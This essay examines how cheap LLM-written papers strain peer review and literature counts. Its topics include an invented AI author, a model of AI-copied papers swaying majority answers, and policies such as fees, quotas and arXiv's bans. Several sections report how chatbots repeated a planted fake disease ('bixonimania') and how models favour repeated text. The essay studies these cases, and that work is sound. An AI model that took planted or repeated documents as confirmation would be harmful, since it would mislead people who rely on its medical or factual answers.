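Replacing referees with AI doesn't remove the influence of the author's identity. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes had LLMs evaluate more than 1,000 economics papers. Fourie reports that the evaluations changed with the authors' affiliation, prominence and gender.

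An author's name can still be useful to readers when referees don't see it. In Fourie's model, suppose 30% of papers from a prestigious university are good, compared with 20% from an obscure one. If the journal rejects the papers its referees can't read, 24% of the prestigious university's unapproved papers are good, compared with 16% of the obscure university's. If the journal uses its AI tool instead, the figures are about 9% and 5%. A missing approval is weaker evidence against a paper that may never have been read, so readers have more reason to consider where its author works.

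### A record for an author who does not exist

Ibrahim and colleagues' fake researcher gained 380 citations, all from papers the team had invented. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) tested whether an invented author could attract attention from other people. They created Rachel So and gave her a Google Scholar profile. Between March and October 2025, they published more than ten AI-written papers under her name, on subjects such as AI and authorship. Their software ensured that every cited work existed.

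So's papers never went through peer review. Journals and preprint servers don't accept AI authors, so the team put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar indexed them. Monperrus and colleagues say that each paper discloses that So is an "AI scientist", but her Google Scholar profile does not make this obvious.

In August 2025 a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of her papers. The same month, *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript, apparently unaware that she did not exist. The team declined. In November the AI search engine Perplexity listed one of her papers as its top source when asked about journals' policies on AI-generated content.

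The experiment shows that a list of papers and a profile can be enough for an editor to treat a name as a qualified person. But one citation by a student and one invitation are modest results, and the team didn't ask the student or the editor what they knew about So. Her subject was also new enough for a handful of papers to stand out, so the experiment doesn't show that an invented author could become prominent in toxicology, where colleagues meet at conferences and know which laboratories do which work.

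Most readers would see no warning signs in the papers themselves. *The Economics of AI Slop* (So) argues that high production costs used to filter out low-effort papers and that LLMs have removed the filter. It has a small formal model, a discussion of its limitations and a reference list. It discloses in its acknowledgements that generative AI was used to prepare it, as many human authors' papers now do.

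People have already reviewed papers under invented names. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 articles from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after finding about 130 suspected fake or stolen reviewer identities, which a group of people had apparently used to approve one another's work. An invented referee would be easier to recommend to an editor if the name already had a plausible publication record, and an LLM could write the reviews.

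### Who loses when readers rely on names?

Relying on authors' names can help readers avoid bad papers, but it can also lead them to ignore good work by unknown researchers. Suppose established authors publish 100 papers on a question, of which 80 are good, and unknown authors publish 400, of which 120 are good. If a reader believes all 500 papers, 40% of the papers she believes are good. If she believes only the established authors, that share rises to 80%, but she ignores 120 of the 200 good papers.

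Now suppose LLMs let unknown authors publish 2,000 papers, of which 150 are good. A reader who believes every paper will be right only 11% of the time, while one who believes only established authors will still be right 80% of the time. Relying on names has become much more useful to the reader, but it also hurts unknown researchers more, because the reader now ignores 150 of their good papers instead of 120. In Kuhle's model, reputation likewise decides which papers succeed once writing takes no effort.

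LLMs seem to have increased output most among researchers who write in a second language. If readers respond to the growing number of papers by considering only famous authors and universities, much of this additional work will go unread. Young researchers will also find it harder to build the records that would make readers trust them later.

A few prominent laboratories often share methods, funders and former students, so their papers are less independent than the same number of papers from unconnected researchers. Ignoring everyone else would therefore hurt readers too, because they would struggle to find an error those laboratories had in common.

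The 80% figure also depends on established authors continuing to work carefully. They can use LLMs to publish more, and any errors may hurt their reputations only years later, if anyone finds them. A famous author whose work nobody examines has less to fear from a careless paper than a doctoral student whose supervisor repeats her analysis.

The councillor could apply a weaker test and count a paper only if a university or laboratory confirms that its author exists and works there. This would exclude Rachel So but not an unknown doctoral student. It would also let through most paper-mill customers, who are real people with real jobs.

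## What happens when readers and AI systems go on counting papers?

Even if the councillor could confirm that every author was real, there would still be more papers than anyone could check. Kuhle models which papers readers check as writing gets easier, and what happens if readers ask an AI for the majority answer instead.

### Ignore, check or trust

In the model, an author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains V from using a correct paper, loses D from using an incorrect one, and gets 0 from ignoring a paper. If she trusts the paper, she can expect ρV − (1 − ρ)D. Checking reduces her payoff by c, so if she checks the paper and uses it only if it is correct, she can expect ρV − c.

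Suppose V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2. The reader does best to ignore authors with a reputation ρ below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check the rest. A higher cost of checking, c, narrows the range she checks from both ends. At c = 2/3 the limits meet at ρ = 2/3, and she checks nobody.

The cost of checking rises when more papers compete for the same readers. Authors in the model gain from each publication even if nobody reads it, so they write more as the cost of writing falls, while readers have no more time. The table shows the model's results for one of Kuhle's examples, in which authors' reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A writing cost of 1 is the lowest at which readers can still check everything.

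| Cost of writing | Number of papers | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all | 100% |
| 1/2 | 1.9 | 0.35 to 0.82 | 52% |
| 1/10 | 9.1 | 0.61 to 0.70 | 11% |
| 1/100 | 89 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 1% |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row, so as writing takes less effort and papers multiply, the share they check shrinks towards zero. They then believe every author with a reputation above 2/3 without checking the work, and ignore everyone else, including unknown authors.

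AI could also reverse this process. The range of authors readers check depends on the effort of writing a paper relative to the time it takes to check one. If AI halved the effort of writing a paper but cut the time needed to check one by three quarters, readers would check a wider range of authors. Proof assistants may have done this in parts of mathematics, but not in field trials.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

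A summary of 10,000 papers takes no longer to read than a summary of 100, so summaries seem to solve the reader's problem. Kuhle considers a summary that reports whichever answer most papers give. The case for trusting it goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors choose between two answers, and each juror is right more than half the time, independently of the others, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority vote.

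If each paper has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of 3 independent papers is right about 90% of the time and the majority of 11 about 99% of the time. But if all 11 copied their answer from one source, the majority is right only as often as that source, which might also be 80% of the time. Goldman's blind followers have the same effect, and Krishna Ladha showed more generally in 1992 how correlated votes weaken the theorem.

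Kuhle's literature contains both kinds of paper. A share s of the papers repeats an AI's answer, which is right with probability p. The authors of the others work independently, and each of these careful papers is right with probability q. If the AI is right, so is the majority. If the AI is wrong, only careful papers can give the right answer, and they make up a share (1 − s)q of the literature. In a large literature, the majority is then right only if

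s < 1 − 1/(2q)

Suppose the AI is wrong and 80% of careful papers are right (q = 0.8). Most papers will then be wrong if more than 37.5% of them repeat the AI's answer. If 300 of 1,000 papers repeat it, 560 of the 700 careful papers are right, and they outnumber the 440 wrong papers. If 400 papers repeat it, 480 papers are right and 520 are wrong. The threshold is lower when careful papers are less reliable. At q = 0.6, it is about 17%.

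### How cheap writing changes the majority

The share of copied papers depends on how much effort each kind of paper takes. Suppose 10 in every 100 authors copy the AI, and independent work takes 10 units of effort. If writing also takes 10 units, a careful paper takes 20 and a copied one takes 10. Authors in the model write twice as many papers when each takes half the effort, so the 10 copiers write 20 papers for every 90 by the others. Copied papers are then 18% of the literature, and the majority is still reliable.

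Now suppose writing takes 1 unit of effort. A careful paper takes 11 units and a copied one takes 1, so each copier writes 11 times as many papers as a careful author. The copiers' share rises to 110 of every 200 papers, or 55%, although they are still 10% of the authors. Their share crosses the 37.5% threshold when the effort of writing falls to about 2.3 units.

Beyond that point, the majority answer is just the AI's answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, the majority answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. However many papers the councillor counted, she would learn no more than by asking the AI once.

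Counting papers may still be useful to a reader. A majority that is right 90% of the time is more reliable than a single careful paper, and at 99% its errors would be rare. The damage in Kuhle's model therefore shrinks as the AI improves. But everyone who relies on the majority makes the same mistakes, so they will not discover them by comparing answers.

Better AI also gives no protection against people who choose the conclusion in advance. If a manufacturer's advocates used AI to write the extra papers, every one of those papers would deny that the pesticide harms bees. With enough of them, the majority of papers would be wrong whenever the pesticide did harm bees.

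### If the AI also reviews papers

Kuhle then lets an AI decide which papers the summary can include. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but only a share r of those that disagree. The threshold becomes

1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

If the AI accepts half of the dissenting papers and q is still 0.8, the threshold falls from 37.5% to about 17%. The literature in which writing costs 10 and 18% of papers are copied was safe without this review but is unsafe with it. Suppose 180 of 1,000 papers repeat a wrong answer. Careful authors wrote the other 820, of which 656 are right and 164 are wrong. The AI accepts 328 of the 656 right papers and all 344 papers that share its mistake, so most of the papers it accepts are wrong.

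An AI that screens papers can make its own wrong answer the majority view among accepted papers, even when no author has used AI. If 800 of 1,000 careful papers are right and the other 200 give the AI's wrong answer, an AI that accepts all of the 200 but only a fifth of the 800 will accept 200 wrong papers and 160 right ones. The wrong answer stays in the majority as long as the AI accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that contradict it.

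Kuhle proposes drawing the summary from preprints that no AI has screened, which restores the original threshold. Kuhle notes that arXiv's rule on review articles would bring the filter back, because it makes preprints depend on peer review. The proposal assumes that the AI rejects correct and incorrect dissent equally often. A referee that could recognise good evidence against its own view would improve the summary.

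### How much depends on the assumptions?

Reporting only the majority answer discards the size of the majority, which is useful. When 55% of papers repeat the AI's answer, 91% of all papers give that answer if it is right, but only 64% do if it is wrong. A reader who knew how many papers repeated the AI and how reliable the others were could tell these cases apart, and she should believe the minority if she saw a 64% majority. The councillor knows neither number, so a 64% majority would look to her like moderate support for the AI's answer.

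The result also depends on the assumption that all copied papers give the same answer. Suppose the copiers use two AIs equally often, each right 90% of the time, and the AIs' errors are independent. If only one AI is wrong, the copied papers cancel out and the careful papers determine the majority. The majority is then wrong only if both AIs are wrong, which happens 1% of the time, instead of 10% with a single AI.

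Real AIs seem to make many of the same mistakes. Kuhle cites *Correlated errors in large language models* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies.

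Authors who use an AI may sometimes disagree with it and work independently. The threshold then applies only to the papers that adopt the AI's answer. If 55% of papers are written with an AI, the majority stays reliable as long as their authors adopt its answer less than about 68% of the time.

The model also fixes the share of authors who copy at 10%, though a lower cost of writing would probably lead more of them to copy. If the share were 20%, the literature would cross the threshold when the cost of writing fell to about 7.1, rather than 2.3. An AI that summarised research perfectly would also leave little reason to do any research, so Kuhle argues that independent work needs a reward that copying does not earn.

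AI might also reduce the effort needed for independent work, though Kuhle's model assumes it doesn't. If writing and independent work each take 1 unit of effort, copied papers make up 18% of the total, the same share as when each takes 10. As in the earlier example with advocates, the majority is at risk only if AI speeds up writing more than research.

A summary could also give copied papers less weight if there were a way to identify them. When they make up 55% of the literature, each would have to count for less than about half a careful paper. If writing cost only 0.1, they would make up 92%, and each could count for no more than about a twentieth of a careful paper. Acknowledgements of AI use would not be enough to set these weights, because an author can have an LLM write up her own independent work.

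### Do language models count?

Kuhle uses majority rule as a simple benchmark. An LLM that answers a question from retrieved documents has no such rule built in, so experiments are needed to show whether it follows the claim that appears in more of the documents.

Early research found that a document's wording influenced language models more than whether it looked scholarly. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models of that time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one web passage for each answer and recorded which answer the model chose. Models chose a passage's answer substantially more often when the passage began by saying it was about the question. Adding scientific references made little difference or slightly hurt. Because each answer had only one passage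 supporting it, the study could not show whether the models counted sources.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the number of sources from the number of times a text appears. They gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, so the answer could not have been in the training data. When the tables named different sources, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

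The researchers then tried to overturn this preference by adding support for a social media user's claim against a government agency's:

| What the models saw in favour of the claim | Average shift in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table, with two users named as its sources | 6.2 |

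Showing the table twice made every model favour the social media claim, even when the same user was named both times. A second user added only about 4 points to the effect of repetition, so these models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

Telling the models to judge the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better, and when combined with an instruction about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79.2%. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were identical. Two hundred papers on bees would at least use different words, and a model that reasons about them might notice that they share a dataset.

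A stronger model can discount copies if it is told where they came from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how four models judged false claims that were each supported by several reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most consistently to a note that all the reports had one source. With ten copies and the note, it rejected every false claim. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more sensible, since having only one source does not make a claim false. But the experimenters wrote the note and did not test whether the model could discover the common source itself, which is what a reader of the literature would need.

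Warnings about copies can also make a model discount separate evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that an instruction could do this when it compared models' conclusions with the exact answer from probability theory. It cites another experiment in which statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or about 4% to 11% of the odds. This loss is small compared with the error from counting one source ten times.

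Some developers now try to teach search agents to tell independent sources from repeated ones. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts an answer as corroborated only if its sources have at least two separate "evidence roots". A news report and a paraphrase of it share one root, while two reporters who each gathered facts about the same event provide two. Scientific papers would be harder to sort. If six teams analyse the same public survey, a judge following these rules might treat their papers as independent because each team did its own analysis, even though all six papers share the survey's errors.

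### Going with the majority of studies

Experiments with real evidence suggest that AI systems struggle when most sources are wrong. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that taking a majority vote over retrieved documents often amplified misinformation when the search returned too much of it. Adding information about each source's credibility improved the results. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over openly available models.

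In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 LLMs the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. The models answered 284 questions, such as whether a treatment made an outcome more or less likely, or made no difference. They could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model matched the reviewers' conclusion on about 62% of the questions.

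Accuracy rose with the share of individual studies that pointed to the reviewers' answer. We would expect this if the models follow the majority of studies, but it does not prove that they do, because questions on which most studies point to the wrong answer are hard for any reader. Polzak and colleagues also used an LLM to decide what each study showed, so if it misread one, the models they were testing may have misread it too.

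All 24 models were less sceptical of weak studies than Cochrane's reviewers were. When the available studies are small or badly designed, the reviewers can conclude that the effect is uncertain even if every study reports a benefit. A model that accepts each study's conclusion will be too confident in those cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may appraise studies better.

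### How a consensus meter gets its percentages

The Consensus Meter shows readers a count of papers. Its 41% "yes" on chess training and schoolwork was 7 papers out of 17. *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (2025), by the librarian Aaron Tay, explains how the software chooses those papers. The software searches about 200 million records and keeps the roughly 1,500 that best match the question. It then ranks these by relevance and by signs of quality, such as citations, date and journal reputation, and summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 of them, depending on the setting. An LLM then labels each paper with the answer that paper gives.

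For paywalled papers, the software often has only the abstract. Oregon State University Libraries notes that the meter appears if at least five papers answer the question directly. With five papers, relabelling one changes the result by 20 percentage points.

Tay, in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, describes the meter as a form of vote counting, with the added problem that it groups papers on somewhat different questions under the same label. Tay considers it a reasonable way to start exploring a literature, but not a small meta-analysis. The additional details can help. In the chess example, a user who looked only at the percentages would have missed that none of the seven "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and that the studies of those kinds were among the more negative ones.

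Because the software uses only 50 papers, the effect of adding new ones depends on how it chooses. Suppose advocates added 2,000 papers to the 10 that report no harm to bees, while the number reporting harm stayed at 200. If the software chose 50 at random, about 45 would report no harm. But it ranks papers higher if they have many citations and appear in respected journals, and most of the new ones would do neither. The ranking therefore gives some protection, at least until the advocates start citing one another or buying citations.

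The ranking also makes the meter a summary of prominent papers, not of the whole literature. In one search Tay describes, the software selected 50 of 573 eligible papers by a method that users cannot inspect. When Tay repeated searches within minutes, the rankings changed slightly, although the top 10 to 20 papers were mostly the same. OpenAI, whose GPT-5 model the software uses, says the software declines to answer if no relevant study meets its quality threshold. That would help with some invented papers, but a threshold based on citations and journals would admit invented papers that had both.

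### Bixonimania

General-purpose chatbots can repeat a claim that has almost no papers behind it. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She published two preprints about it under a nonexistent author's name. In them she thanked Starfleet Academy, listed funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and stated that the papers were made up.

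Several chatbots described the condition as real. Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on an article in *Nature*, gives the dates:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Two blog posts about bixonimania appear on Medium |
| 13 April | Microsoft's Copilot calls it an interesting and relatively rare condition; Google's Gemini advises seeing an eye specialist |
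| 26 April | The first preprint appears |
| 27 April | Perplexity says that it affects one person in 90,000 |
| 6 May | The second preprint appears |

Copilot and Gemini gave their answers about the fake disease almost two weeks before the first preprint, so if the dates are right, two blog posts were enough to produce those answers. News reports often present this instead as a case of chatbots trusting fake research. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, says that chatbots began to describe the disease within weeks of the two studies, which looked trustworthy because they resembled medical papers.

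Scholarly formatting may still have made the problem worse. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports on a separate study in which 20 LLMs were more likely to repeat and elaborate on false medical information when it looked like a clinical document than when it looked like a social media post. Wan and colleagues found no such effect from adding references to a web passage, but they changed only that feature rather than the whole format, and they tested older models.

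Chatbots did not usually suggest bixonimania first. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, that chatbots started with conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. Other chatbots named it because the user had asked about it directly. A patient with sore eyes was therefore less likely to hear of it than the news reports made it seem.

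People repeated the claim too. Three researchers in India cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, in Smithsonian Magazine, points out that anyone who had read the preprints would have noticed that they were fake. Until the retraction, an AI looking for confirmation could have found a peer-reviewed paper that treated the disease as real but added no evidence for it.

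The chatbots' answers were still inconsistent two years later. Futurism reports that ChatGPT told *Nature* the condition was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. Perplexity called it an emerging disease, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. OpenAI said its current models gave safer and more accurate medical information, and Google said the earlier answers had come from older models.

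Bixonimania was easy to fake because no other papers mentioned it. Researchers don't publish studies to show that an unheard-of disease does not exist, so every document a search could find described it as real. Rachel So's paper probably became Perplexity's top source for a similar reason. Two invented preprints would barely change the councillor's count of 210 papers on bees, but if she asked about a pesticide launched last month, they might be the only papers she found.

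## Can fees, limits and penalties make publication informative again?

Some journals and preprint servers have started to respond to the growing number of papers by charging authors for each submission or limiting how many papers a person may submit, and arXiv bans authors who have clearly not checked what an LLM wrote for them. Software that makes papers easier to check could also help, because readers would then rely less on signs of the effort behind a paper.

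### Charging for each submission

A submission fee replaces some of the effort that LLMs have removed. In the earlier example based on Tiokhin and colleagues' model, weak papers began to reach the high-ranking journal when the cost of submitting fell from 2 to 0.5. A fee worth 1.5 would keep them out again.

Many leading economics journals already charge a submission fee. In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) examined the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers and found that 113 charged a fee, including 34 of the top 50 and 1 of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143.

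In Fourie's model, an author can try a journal or send her paper straight to the next one down the ranking. If we ignore discounting, she tries the journal when

p(V − N) − w ≥ f

where p is her chance of acceptance, V is the value of publishing there, N is the value of going to the next journal, w is the cost of waiting for a decision and f is the fee. Suppose V = 10, N = 4 and w = 0.7. An author with a good paper (p = 0.5) gains 2.3 before the fee, and one with a weak paper (p = 0.2) gains 0.5, so a fee of 1 deters only the second. If the journal decides faster and w falls to 0.1, the weak paper's gain rises to 1.1 and the same fee no longer deters its author. Slow journals already charge a price in time.

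An author who won't pay can still send her paper to a cheaper journal. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces the total demand for referees only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that require fewer reports. A fee would change the councillor's total even less, because she counts a paper wherever it appears. The number of weak papers in her search would fall only if nearly every journal and preprint server charged.

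Paying a fee also shows that somebody had money, not that they did research. Fourie points out that a fee selects the authors who most value the attempt to publish, and that these authors have the best papers only if authors with better papers value the attempt more. In the earlier example, five advocates wrote 2,000 papers without doing any research, while 100 researchers wrote 247. At $143 per paper, the advocates would owe $286,000 and the researchers about $35,000. Five advocates would probably have to stop, but a pesticide manufacturer could easily pay that much.

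Charging authors only when a journal accepts their paper does not seem to keep out careless work. *Academ-AI* (2024) collected published articles that appeared to contain undisclosed AI text. Of the journals that published them, 33 were listed in a large directory of open-access journals, and 28 of those (85%) charged authors to publish, compared with 34% of the directory's other journals. They also tended to charge more. A journal collects a publication charge only if it accepts the paper, but it keeps a submission fee even if it rejects the paper.

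The right fee also depends on how many papers a journal can review. *One prompt, one paper* (Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026) derives the best fee and review capacity for journals as AI increases submissions. Lawford (2026) cites it in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*.

### Making authors choose their best papers

Lawford compares fees with quotas, which limit how many papers each author may submit. Under a quota, each paper an author submits takes the place of another she could have sent, so she has a reason to send her best work. This works without the journal having to judge quality or detect AI.

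Suppose an author has 10 manuscripts whose quality is spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, and she may submit 2. If she ranks them correctly, the average quality of the two she submits is

1 − (2 + 1) / (2 × (10 + 1)) = 0.86

compared with 0.5 for all ten. If AI lets her write 20 manuscripts of the same kind, the average rises to 0.93, while referees still receive only two. Lawford does not claim that AI improves science here. The extra manuscripts may be weak, but the author can leave them in a drawer.

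A fee that produced the same number of submissions would do slightly better, with an average of 0.90, if it deterred all authors equally. An author with four excellent papers could submit all four, and one with none could submit nothing. But a fee deters some authors far more than others. In a simple version of Lawford's example, the quota gives better papers once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the average. Research budgets probably vary much more than that.

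As authors write more manuscripts, the fee has to rise to keep the number of submissions steady, and it can exclude some authors. Suppose each author has 8 manuscripts, the journal can handle an average of 2 per author, and the fee weighs twice as heavily on half the authors as on the other half. At the required fee, the more burdened half submit nothing and the others submit 4 manuscripts each. The average quality is 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota of 2. If better researchers are also more sensitive to fees, as talented doctoral students without grants might be, the fee does even worse.

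The quota works only if authors can tell which of their papers are best. Lawford cites a survey in which authors at a computer science conference typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 25%. Such overconfidence doesn't matter to a quota as long as authors rank their papers in the right order. Lawford also cites a study by Buxin Su and colleagues of another conference, where authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than referees' scores did. This is some evidence that authors can rank their own work, although citations measure attention as well as quality.

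Under a quota of two papers, an advocate who wants people to believe that a pesticide is harmless will submit the two most likely to convince them, which may not be the two with the best evidence. The quota therefore limits her output without making her papers more reliable.

Several journals adopted submission quotas in 2026. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July, after submissions tripled in a year and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two. *The Accounting Review* now allows each author eight first submissions in 24 months. *California Management Review* already had a quota, found it insufficient and added a fee in September.

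SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, instead refused papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that this eased the pressure on moderators while they wrote a new policy. People could still have flooded the server with papers on other topics.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three awaiting a decision. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many separate papers a person could produce, and moderators dealt individually with the few who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit hard to identify. arXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

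arXiv's other reasons concern its volunteers and the authors who wait for them. The submissions of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich's complaint that a few authors with many poor papers can delay everyone else's "for days or weeks". arXiv also reports more thin papers on narrow subjects and more cases of one study divided into several papers. The limit gives authors a reason to combine such papers, which would make a count slightly more informative.

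Times Higher Education reports that arXiv nevertheless received 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. With a limit of two papers each, that required at least 21,076 submitters. The limit affects only people who would have uploaded more than two papers, so it cannot stop growth from a larger number of authors. One month is also too short to judge the rule, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

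A research group can also get round arXiv's limit, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will have different co-authors submit. A group of ten could upload 20 papers a month this way. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* plans a stricter rule for 2027, which will limit each listed author to three submissions a year. Lawford warns that counting a paper fully against every co-author may discourage collaboration.

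### Why identities matter

A limit per person makes papers scarce only if one person cannot easily open several accounts. Suppose the five advocates could upload only to arXiv and had a year to produce their 2,000 papers. With one account each, they could upload 24 papers apiece, or 120 in total. The limit would not affect the 100 researchers, who average about 2.5 papers each. The table shows how quickly additional accounts would undo the limit.

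| Accounts per advocate | Advocates' papers | Researchers' papers | Researchers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 247 | 67% |
| 4 | 480 | 247 | 34% |
| 17 | 2,000 | 247 | 11% |

With 17 accounts each, the advocates can upload everything they write, so the researchers' share is as low as it was without a limit.

Until January 2026, a new arXiv submitter needed only an email address from a research institution. Data & Society calls such addresses "leaky signals", because alumni and hospital staff can have them too. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that an established arXiv author in the same field must now endorse each first-time submitter. Each new account therefore requires the cooperation of someone with a reputation to protect.

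The endorsement rule makes it harder to create a fictional author like Rachel So, but an honest newcomer without contacts may struggle to find an endorser. Dishonest researchers could also sell endorsements, as paper mills already sell places on author lists. And a manufacturer can recruit real people with genuine accounts. With no false identities, 84 of them could submit all 2,000 papers to arXiv by uploading about 24 each.

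A limit benefits only the sites that apply it. Someone who reaches arXiv's limit can post the next paper on another server or a personal website, where Google Scholar may find it. A search that includes all these sources would still count the paper.

### Banning careless authors

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain plain evidence that nobody checked an LLM's output. Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A moderator reports the paper, the section chair confirms the evidence, and the authors can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). After the ban ends, authors can post a paper on arXiv only if a journal or conference has already accepted it through peer review.

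A ban costs careful authors almost nothing, which makes it different from a fee. Suppose uploading is free and a paper is worth 1 to its author, whether or not she has checked it. A ban would cost her 15. Moderators catch 10% of careless papers and wrongly punish 1 in 1,000 careful ones. The expected gain is then

- for a careless paper, 1 − 0.10 × 15 = −0.5
- for a careful paper, 1 − 0.001 × 15 = 0.985

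Only careful authors upload, so a paper on the site is evidence of care even though it was free to submit. Penn and Számadó's objection to explaining the peacock's tail as a costly signal applies here, because the threat of a penalty keeps authors honest even if they never incur it.

The threat of a ban fails if moderators catch too few papers. At a 5% chance of detection, a careless paper brings an expected gain of 0.25, so careless authors upload again. The threat also fails if a banned author can return under another name. If she loses only 2 by taking a new identity, instead of 15, a careless paper brings an expected gain of 0.8 even when moderators catch one in ten. Bans, like limits, therefore depend on preventing authors from easily taking new identities.

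In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity specialists welcomed arXiv's rule but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale. According to Economist Writing Every Day, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a more modest aim for the penalties, which was largely to stop newcomers and "bad actors" from trying again and again.

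Vitomir Kovanovic, writing in ScienceAlert, objects that the ban applies to every listed author. Some papers have hundreds of authors, each of whom works on one part and trusts colleagues to do the rest. Equally careful people would therefore face very different risks depending on how many co-authors they have. If each author has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving an invented reference in the text, a paper by 3 authors has a 0.3% chance of containing one, and a paper by 300 authors has a 26% chance.

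But a large group can reduce this risk by asking one member to check the final reference list, which takes a minute or two per entry. arXiv bans authors only when there is plain evidence of unchecked AI output. The objection would be stronger if the ban also covered faults that only a specialist could notice, such as a subtle error in a colleague's measurements.

That narrow scope also limits what readers can infer from the ban. Kovanovic notes that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for bad evidence or illogical arguments. An author who deletes the chatbot's comments and looks up every reference avoids the ban, even if she invented the data. The advocates in the example could take these steps for all 2,000 papers.

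### Could researchers be liable for errors?

*The Last Costly Signal* (2026) argues that generative AI makes signals of competence collapse and that liability sustains markets for expert services. An LLM can imitate a structural engineer's report, but it does not pay damages if the building fails. A client who cannot judge the calculations may still trust an engineer who would have to pay, because accepting that liability is cheap for an engineer whose calculations are sound but not for an incompetent one.

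Liability for wrong results would suit science badly, because careful research is often wrong. Suppose 20% of careful papers and 40% of careless ones are wrong, and publishing either is worth 1. Damages of 4 for each wrong paper would cost careful authors 0.8 on average and careless ones 1.6. Only careful authors would publish, but they would lose most of the benefit, and those who tested risky ideas would probably stop first. Somebody would also have to decide which papers were wrong, which the councillor cannot do and which can take decades.

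Lawsuits can also deter the people who check research. In 2023 the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino sued Harvard University and three researchers for at least $25 million after the researchers published evidence of manipulated data in her papers. A judge dismissed the defamation claims the next year, but a critic without money or legal help might have stayed silent.

Liability for conduct is more promising. Researchers can guarantee that an experiment took place and that they reported its data honestly, even if they cannot guarantee that their conclusion is true. An honest author would rarely have to pay under such a guarantee. American law already imposes similar liability on recipients of federal grants. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified research data to obtain and keep grants. The former employee who reported it received $33.75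 million of the settlement. Such rewards give insiders a reason to report fraud that referees could not see.

The councillor would benefit most if a paper stated who guaranteed its data and what they would lose if the guarantee were false. A university could guarantee its own staff's data, but it would have little reason to do so for people it did not know, so independent researchers would again find it harder to be believed.

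### Can software do the checking?

Faster checking would make penalties more effective. If the number of papers grows twentyfold and checkers also work 20 times faster, they can examine the same share as before, and the same penalty still deters careless authors. The economist Deryugina expects AI tools to find statistical errors and weak methods before a human referee sees a manuscript. She also thinks authors will abandon more of their weak projects early, because AI lets them test an idea before they invest much in it.

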